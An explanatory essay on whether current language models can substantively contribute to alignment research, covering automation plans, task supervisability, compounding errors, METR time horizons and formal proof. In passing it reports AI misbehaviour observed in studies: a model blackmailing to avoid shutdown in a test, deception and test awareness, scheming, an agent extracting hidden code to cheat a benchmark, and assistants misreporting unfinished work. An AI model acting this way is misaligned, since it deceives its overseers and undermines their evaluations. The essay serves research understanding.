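# Can current language models make substantive contributions to alignment research?

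## What alignment research involves and what counts as a contribution

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. The failures it deals with range from small ones, such as a coding assistant reporting an unfinished job as finished, to larger ones, such as a model resorting to blackmail in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. Researchers in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government bodies study how such behaviour arises, how to detect it and how training can prevent it. Many also work on how to keep control of systems so capable that people can no longer judge their work by reading it, a problem that does not yet fully exist.

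Since 2022, several prominent researchers have proposed giving AI systems a growing share of alignment research. Whether current language models can do this work depends on which part of it is meant and on what counts as a contribution.

### Models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model cannot erase an earlier token, but it can write a correction later. Developers also train the network on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more probable.

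Recent models write working text, usually called reasoning, before they give the answer. The model generates this text token by token as well, and each new token can draw on the intermediate results already written, so the model can split a problem into parts, or try an approach and drop it. How much this helps varies. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, got 48% right at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. No other model improved with more reasoning in both of the formats tested.

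A model on its own only returns text. To do research, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. When the model's text contains a request to run a program, the harness runs the program, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. Repeating this loop lets the model search the web, write code, read the error messages and try again. A model in such a loop is called an agent. An agent's results therefore depend on the harness as well as the model.

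### Three kinds of work

Most alignment research today is empirical. In 2025, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception in tests, and the company removed most of the deception before release. In *Alignment Is Not Solved*, Jan Leike (2025) describes how his colleagues at Anthropic do this kind of work. They change the model's training, for example by adding written examples of good conduct or new reinforcement-learning exercises, and then measure the effect with automated auditing. An auditing agent receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. After one round of changes, harmful conduct by models working as agents fell to essentially zero, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

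Leike calls this measure very imperfect. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, so the team also examined the model's internal workings to estimate how much that mattered. For Claude Opus 4.5, they found and removed a set of training data that made the model more alert to tests. The resulting model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

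Mathematical work proves something about an idealised version of a system or procedure. One such procedure is debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim before a human judge who could not assess the whole argument alone. Suppose the claim rests on a deductive argument in the shape of a tree. Each statement follows from b statements below it, and after d levels the tree ends in statements simple enough for the judge to check. There are b^d of these end points, or a million if b is 10 and d is 6. If the claim is false and the inferences are valid, at least one of the b statements directly below it must also be false, because valid inferences from true premises cannot yield a false conclusion. The opposing debater names a false one, and the same reasoning then applies to that statement. After d steps the debaters reach a false end point, so the judge has to check only that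 statement rather than all b^d. If every statement in the tree is true, the opponent has no false end point to lead the judge to.

The proof assumes that the opponent can always find the false statement, that the judge makes no mistakes about end points, and that the argument is deductive throughout. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved a related result in computational complexity theory. Other theorists study idealised agents and ask, for instance, when a perfectly rational agent would let people switch it off.

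Conceptual work is needed when neither experiment nor proof can settle a question in time. For example, Anthropic's audits found almost no harmful conduct of one kind in its recent models. One argument is that this bodes well for much more capable models, because capabilities have grown in fairly small steps and simple changes to training have worked at each step. Another is that it implies little about them, because researchers can still understand the outputs they are correcting and may not be able to later. Leike is optimistic, yet he describes present work as alignment on "easy mode". Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned, but he titled the essay in which he says so *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The decisive experiment would put a powerful and possibly misaligned system where it could do serious harm, so nobody can responsibly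 run it.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The debate proof and the argument about future models differ most in how anyone could judge their quality. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks, an idea taken from a 2024 post by Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a stated theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear success criteria that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output.

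People can supervise some fuzzy tasks well. They can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot write down the rule they use, and their judgements of ordinary prose are reliable enough to train models on. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise tasks" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which physicists widely accepted in the nineteenth century and abandoned only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment research on very capable systems may have no safe equivalent of those experiments, so Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to contain serious errors that nobody detects.

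Proving the debate theorem is a crisp task once someone has stated it. Whether its assumptions fit real debates is a fuzzy question, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that they fit the most important case, an overall assessment of whether a new model is safe. Such an assessment combines many uncertain, interdependent judgements, which a deductive tree represents poorly. The argument about what an audit implies for a more capable model is among the harder tasks to supervise.

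The deception experiment falls in between. Its code either runs or fails, but someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to read an ambiguous transcript. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly relaxed about this kind of judgement in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He classes most empirical alignment research as normal science, like biology or physics, where experts have a good record of telling strong work from weak. He thinks alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can experiment on a model's behaviour and internals at the speed of a computer. He is more concerned about conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking and arguing about it. That method has left a great deal of lasting disagreement in philosophy and futurism, his standard examples.

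The TASTE study shows how much researchers can disagree in a routine research judgement. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals that a model had written. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This may be partly because proposals from a single model can be close in quality. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed proposals in pairs and only judgements made with strong confidence were kept. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred, and estimated that experts would agree with the recorded preference in 77% of them. Fable 5 scored highest of any model, at 60%, which is only narrowly better than chance. A model that reached 77% would have shown that it can predict researchers'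 preferences, but those preferences may themselves be wrong.

Fuzzy tasks are also rarer in benchmarks than in real work because they are expensive to grade. *Benchmarking real work* (2026) makes this criticism of HCAST, a widely used set of tasks for AI agents, and concludes that such benchmarks might overestimate what models can do on long projects.

### What counts as a contribution

Models can help researchers in three ways, graded here as inspiration, assisted results and autonomous results. Suppose a researcher is stuck on a theorem about debate. If a model gives her a faulty proof, but she sees from where it fails which assumption she needs, the model has provided inspiration, because its output prompted her idea but was not itself a usable result. If the model instead supplies a correct lemma, and she builds the rest of the proof around it and has the whole proof checked, the result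 is assisted. If an agent takes the stated theorem and returns a complete proof that passes checking, with no human help after the question was set, the result is autonomous.

People may still contribute a lot to an autonomous result, since finding the right question is often the hard part of research. When someone generates a hundred attempts and picks the one that works, the result is assisted because the picking is part of the work, but it can remain autonomous if a proof-checking program makes the selection.

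A substantive contribution, whether assisted or autonomous, must pass four tests. First, it must be correct. A program can formally check a proof and other people can repeat an experiment, but only readers' scrutiny can test a conceptual argument. Second, it must be new. Models learn from an enormous literature, so a proof that surprises the person who asked for it may already be in print. Whether models produce new insights at all became openly disputed in 2025.

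The result must matter to the problem. A true and original theorem about idealised agents may not apply to any system that a company will build, and a training method can improve a score without changing the underlying behaviour. Researchers agree least when applying this test. Carlsmith points out that they disagree even about which existing alignment research is good, so a standard such as "the level of top human experts" leaves open which experts count.

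Finally, the model must have supplied an essential part, meaning one that somebody would have to replace if it were removed. A lemma, a hypothesis or the working code of an experiment qualifies, but tidying up the prose of a finished paper does not. Leike reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now writes almost all of his team's research code. By this test that is a real contribution to engineering, though it doesn't show who had the idea for the experiments.

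### The proposal to automate alignment research

Most later discussion refers to a plan that Leike set out while working on alignment at OpenAI. *A minimal viable product for alignment* (Leike, 2022) takes its title from the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is still worth having. Leike argued that people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, so they should aim for the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors. The system would not need to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It would not need access to the open internet either. Leike saw a shortage of talent as the field's main constraint, and thought automation would let organisations make progress by spending money on computing power.

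The plan rests on the claim that evaluating an idea is often easier than having one. Leike asked his readers to imagine the best of 100 alignment ideas sampled from a future model, or the best of a million. A commenter on the post at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, objected that this search would favour strategies that look promising to a human reviewer. A larger pool gives a merely persuasive idea more chances to be picked. The 53% agreement in the TASTE study gives the objection some support, at least for untested proposals. The objection is weaker where an experiment or a proof checker can sort the ideas.

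OpenAI made the plan company policy in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team was to have 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date and four years to solve the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its immediate goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of computing power. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the attraction was that OpenAI could in effect recruit more staff just by buying more processors. His host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the phrase "human-level" was a problem because AI systems are rarely at human level in anything. The chat models of the time, for example, knew more facts than any person but were worse than people at arithmetic.

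Carlsmith's essay of April 2025 is the fullest case for the plan, and it sets a higher bar than Leike had. It requires at least AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research as well as top human experts. Building this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the AI researcher first and then use its help. If they could not build the superintelligence unaided, starting with the AI researcher might be the only way to succeed. Carlsmith names three conditions for success. People must be able to evaluate the research; they must prevent scheming, in which an AI system deliberately works against them in pursuit of power, or get good research even from a system that schemes; and they must put in enough time, money and computing power.

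Carlsmith would automate empirical research first and use it to find out how far people can trust AI systems with conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. If they can, the same methods of supervision might let people evaluate alignment arguments that they could not evaluate alone.

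Others reject the plan outright. Dickens, in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), sees it as an admission of defeat because the companies do not expect to solve the problem, cannot say how hard it is, and propose to rely on a technique nobody has used. Leike has become more confident since 2022, but he concedes that, despite a good deal of effort, his team made little progress in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, among which he counts automated alignment research. He proposes making as much of the work as possible measurable.

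### Why the pace matters

Leike acknowledged the main worry about his plan in his original post. Day-to-day empirical alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research, so a system that can do one can probably do the other, and might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He thought machine-learning research would probably be automated anyway. Carlsmith describes what would happen if alignment research were not automated too. AI systems would help build more capable AI systems at an ever faster pace, while safety work still depended on a small number of slow human researchers. They would not have enough time unless little work turned out to be needed or developers held back. This gap in progress would also be hard to see in overall measures of usefulness, because a model can help a lot with code and little with theory, as the alignment theorist Abram Demski complained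 in 2024.

Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that we should expect such a gap because alignment researchers cannot safely get the same feedback as capabilities researchers. A company training an AI system to make money, for example, can start with a simulated trading account, move to a real one and finally let the system run a business. The risk grows with each step, but the company learns something at every stage and can survive a failure. Similarly, benchmark scores eventually show whether an idea for making models more capable works. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training, so they have to rely on safer, less direct measures that may not track what they care about.

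Carlsmith sees some opposing factors. Models that cheat on tests or flatter their users cause problems in capability research too, so companies have a commercial reason to fix those faults. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power. But a failed training run wastes a company's time and money, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system because of a flawed argument may not get a second attempt.

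Griffin adds that comparing the speed of the two fields is imprecise, since their progress has no common unit. The more precise question is whether researchers will have solved alignment for a given level of capability by the time systems reach it. He thinks the answer may depend on how far research on measurable goals also advances those that nobody can measure, which researchers disagree about.

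## Long chains of reasoning and how errors build up

Research takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. A false lemma undermines the theorem built on it, and a bug in data-preparation code can ruin every experiment that uses the data. An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a project, so even a small risk of error at each step would seem to make failure likely.

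### A simple model of compounding errors

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and nobody repairs them. The probability that n steps are all right is then p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100 this is about 37%, and with n = 500 it is below 1%. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent critic of language models, relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of his slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" refers to generating text token by token.)

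Checking each step makes a long chain of reasoning much more likely to succeed. Suppose a test suite or a second reader catches 90% of errors as they occur, and these are fixed before the next step. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 90%. Without the check, the model would have to make a tenth as many errors to do as well. Formal proof is the extreme case, since a program checks every step.

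In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearranged the formula to find how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate s. With per-step accuracy p, the number is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement in accuracy makes the achievable task ten times as long, even though it looks negligible on a benchmark of short questions.

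The assumptions rarely hold in practice. Steps differ in difficulty, so an average accuracy of 99% could come from 99 trivial steps and one that the model always gets wrong, in which case it never completes the task. Errors also depend on one another, because a wrong intermediate result affects every step that uses it. But models correct some of their mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. These models still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback.

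### Carrying out a known plan

When a model fails at a long task, it may have chosen a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated these execution errors by supplying the plan and the knowledge. For the knowledge, they gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. For the plan, they gave it one or more of those words in every turn, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

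Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant p.

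Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline: longer text might be harder to process, or a model's earlier mistakes might make further mistakes more likely. To separate these, they inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the conversation history and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length had some effect. But it fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A likely cause is that models are trained to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with another one.

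Larger models also showed this effect. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but got worse as the share of errors inserted into the history rose. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of agents, including web shopping.

The effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong. This might be because reinforcement learning had trained them to reach correct results rather than to continue a text. It might also be because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason, while telling them to verify their answers helped only partly. A harness that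 removes failed attempts from an agent's context may therefore help more than telling the agent to check its answers.

The group also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the large models it tested could add more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are from 2025, so the figures probably understate what current ones can do.

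However, the task is far simpler than research, because a model can add the numbers in any order and each step has one right answer. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a more basic limit. They tested models on puzzles that they could make harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people waiting to cross a river. The disk puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

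Shojaee and colleagues compared pairs of similar models with and without reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They concluded that reasoning delays this collapse but leaves the same fundamental limits in place.

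*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared within weeks as a reply, and its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three objections. First, models have an output limit, and a full list of moves for a large puzzle may exceed it. Second, some of the puzzles had no solution, so an automatic scoring program would mark every answer to them as a failure. Third, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since one short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size. Asking for a program that prints the moves would test whether a model has the rule without requiring thousands of lines of output.

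Sinha and colleagues accept that the models failed, but they attribute the failure to execution. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong. The simple formula shows how execution errors could look like a sudden collapse. The number of moves doubles with each disk, so a model with a constant 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the seven-disk tower 88% of the time, the ten-disk tower 36% and the twelve-disk tower less than 2%.

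Including unsolvable puzzles was a clear flaw in the test, and errors in execution explain much of the rest without a separate limit on reasoning. Later models also weaken the original conclusion. GPT-5 came out two months after Apple's paper, and its 2,176 correct additions exceed the 2,047 moves needed to solve an eleven-disk Tower of Hanoi. This evidence is indirect because the tasks differ, but it makes a general barrier at around a thousand steps implausible. An agent that can execute code can also avoid the problem by writing a short program. Few research tasks reduce to such a simple rule, though, so the dispute provides little evidence about whether models can find a good plan.

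### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well agents perform tasks in which they must find the plan as well as carry it out. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it estimates the human time instead. An agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

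A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

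METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. GPT-4's 50% horizon in 2023 was about four minutes. However, METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains the difficulty using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and METR had too few harder ones to establish an upper limit. Estimates of shorter horizons look more reliable. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals.

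Cheating is a further problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. An automatic scorer can therefore record a success when the model has avoided the work. The simple formula doesn't account for this because it treats each step as either right or wrong.

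Mistakes are also easier to recover from in METR's tasks than in much real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between the two, which includes automatic scoring and the rarity of tasks that punish mistakes. An agent that can rerun the tests after a mistake has many chances to fix it. METR reports that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically.

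*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

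### Whether the failure rate is constant

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding model to METR's data by assuming that an agent faces the same risk of failure in each minute a human would need for the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life. The success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), so the 80% horizon should be log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

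With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is only 3 hours 6 minutes. The real gap may be wider, because 16 hours is a lower bound and a longer 50% horizon would raise the predicted 80% horizon. The prediction was also too high for earlier systems. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a ratio of about three.

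Ord has since abandoned the model. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him by adding a parameter k that lets the failure rate change during a task. The success rate becomes exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the overall scale. A value of k = 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower value gives a declining one. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord points out that this means agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

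With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the predicted 80% horizon is about 2.4 hours, so the measured value lies between the two predictions. The predictions differ much more at 99% reliability, where a constant failure rate gives a horizon of about 14 minutes and k = 0.6 gives about 50 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. So nobody knows how long a task a current agent can do with 99% reliability, which much useful work requires.

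Even when failure appears to become less likely as a task goes on, this may be a statistical illusion caused by mixing easier and harder tasks. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common and each has a constant failure rate, so that an agent's success rate halves with every hour of task length on one kind and every ten hours on the other. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks cuts the combined success rate from 72% to 56%. Going from ten to eleven hours cuts it only from 25% to 23%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind.

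Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a constant or even a rising failure rate within tasks, and proposes a test that uses repeated runs. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar two-hour task, so both runs should succeed as often as a single run succeeds on two-hour tasks. If the rate declines, both should succeed less often. Zhao found no clear evidence of a decline for any model in METR's data. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, the evidence favoured a rate that does not decline. In the newer dataset, the main analysis favoured such a rate for nine of ten strong models, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed.

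The test assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, which METR's data cannot confirm. Long tasks may be harder for agents than their human times suggest. Settling this would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, and that Zhao checked the proofs and results. If these are correct, the paper is an AI-assisted contribution to research on measuring AI, which is close to alignment research but not part of it.

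### Consistent and inconsistent errors

How errors build up matters for safety as well as usefulness. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that fails haphazardly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme and several partner institutions, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of failure accounts for more of the error by splitting it into bias and variance.

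Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 12 in every run, and another answers 8 in half its runs and 12 in the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4. The first model's error is all bias, because its runs agree on a wrong answer, and the second model's error is all variance, because its runs differ but average to the right answer. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used versions of this measure for multiple-choice questions and for code, where they recorded which tests each solution passed.

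The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so they also compared runs on the same question. Runs longer than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although their accuracy was similar.

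This does not show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a run may instead grow long because the model is already uncertain or has made a mistake. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, as did combining several answers. Larger Qwen3 models became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Their total error still fell, so a higher share of error from variance need not mean more haphazard failures.

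Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This inference goes well beyond their data, which come from older models and short tasks. A small share of consistent errors could also matter more than a large share of random ones if the consistent errors concern safety. A firmer practical lesson is that repeating a run and comparing the answers reveals variance but not bias, because a mistake the model makes every time doesn't show up as a difference between answers.

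### Research steps that nobody can check

For alignment research, the most important number in the simple model may be the share of errors that a check catches. With 99% accuracy per step over 100 steps, the chance of success is 61% if the check catches half of the errors and 90% if it catches nine in ten. Repeating the review may not help, because if half of a model's errors look right to every available reviewer, the chance of success cannot rise above 61%. Hard-to-supervise tasks have this problem, and nobody can measure the share of missed errors without some independent way of finding the truth.

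Much of the engineering in alignment research resembles METR's tasks in that an agent can try again when code crashes or a test fails. Long sequences of work are therefore no longer a barrier in themselves, but agents may still handle shorter sequences than METR's figures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

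A wrong step in a conceptual argument produces no error message. There is often no agreed answer to check against, so researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary between runs but not how biased they are. The formula p^n can be too pessimistic here, since an argument with several independent lines of support may survive the loss of one. It can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that a sequence of correct steps produces a useful result. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If a researcher or a model chooses the wrong thing to measure, doing every later step accurately will not correct that mistake.

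## Mathematical proof

Errors in a long argument do less damage in mathematics than in most research, because a program can check a proof written in a formal language. In the autumn of 2026, models helped settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. Experts are still trying to understand several of these proofs, and some of the written versions may contain unnoticed errors.

### Answers, proofs and formal proofs

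Many tests of mathematical ability ask only for a final answer, such as a number, because a program can compare it with the right one. But a bad argument can also lead to a true conclusion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof relies on factorising the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a number that cannot be negative when x is at least −1.

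An ordinary proof leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, so its reliability depends on how carefully experts read it. A formal proof includes every step. Its author writes both the statement and the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each inference against fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them.

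Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what people meant, or whether a formal proof matches the English proof that comes with it. Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty factorisation to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked for a translation into Lean. The model returned a proof that passed the check because it used the correct factorisation. A user who saw only that the check had passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

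### The loop and where it breaks

Systems that attempt research problems usually write several drafts. The website *10 Problems* publishes prompts for a typical loop. The prompts require the model to mark each step that depends on something unproved, check every key deduction, and give the result a status, such as "Solved" or "Documented Failure". The user then tells the model to work on whatever is still open, repeating this until the problem is solved. In one variant, the user passes the drafts back and forth between two OpenAI models. Another prompt makes a model act as an expert grader.

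A grader of this kind may share the solver's blind spots, but Lean doesn't. When a model writes a formal proof, Lean reports the steps it cannot verify, and the model revises them until the whole file passes. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early prover of this kind that OpenAI trained. It solved high-school competition problems, including two adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the harder results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), a model found the proof, people and the model wrote it up, and a model translated it into Lean only afterwards.

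When proofs aren't checked in Lean, one false lemma can invalidate several papers. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error was in one manuscript, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction.

Fluent prose can also hide a gap in a proof. Researchers can measure how often this happens by asking a model to prove something false, since any such proof must contain a mistake. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev took problems from 2025 competitions, had a model alter them so that the statements became false, and had experts review the altered versions. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement and tried to prove it 29% of the time. Changing the prompts and training models on examples of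 this fault reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. GPT-5 is much weaker than the systems behind the results of late 2026, so the figure may overstate the present risk. The risk still matters to a researcher working on her own conjecture, because she doesn't know whether it is true and may want to hear that it is. A simple precaution is to ask for a proof in one run and a counterexample in another, without indicating in either which is expected.

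Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement, but it cannot detect that a problem was formalised incorrectly. Polu and Bailey (2022) discussed an early case on a Lean forum. A student contractor formalising a school algebra problem had typed f where the original had g, and OpenAI's prover had proved the resulting statement, which was much easier than the original. In the worst case, a slip like this makes the assumptions contradict each other. For example, a statement might assume that f(x) = ax + b and f(x) = bx + a for every x, and that a and b differ. Setting x to 0 gives b = a, which contradicts the last assumption. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion.

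### From olympiad problems to open questions

Early in 2025, models were poor at writing proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, and experts graded the full solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and every other model scored below 5%. These models had done well on competitions that ask only for a number, which had given a misleading impression of their reasoning. By July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

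Olympiad problems have known solutions. Feldman and Karbasi (2025) proposed a harder standard, the *Gödel Test*, in which a model must prove simple conjectures that nobody has yet proved. They gave GPT-5 five problems in combinatorial optimisation, the study of choosing the best option from a huge but finite set. For each problem, they supplied one or two relevant papers and withheld their own conjecture. GPT-5 produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems. On one of these, it derived a different guarantee from the one they expected, and checking it showed them that their conjecture was false. GPT-5 failed on a problem that required combining results from two papers. On the hardest problem, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but could not analyse it correctly.

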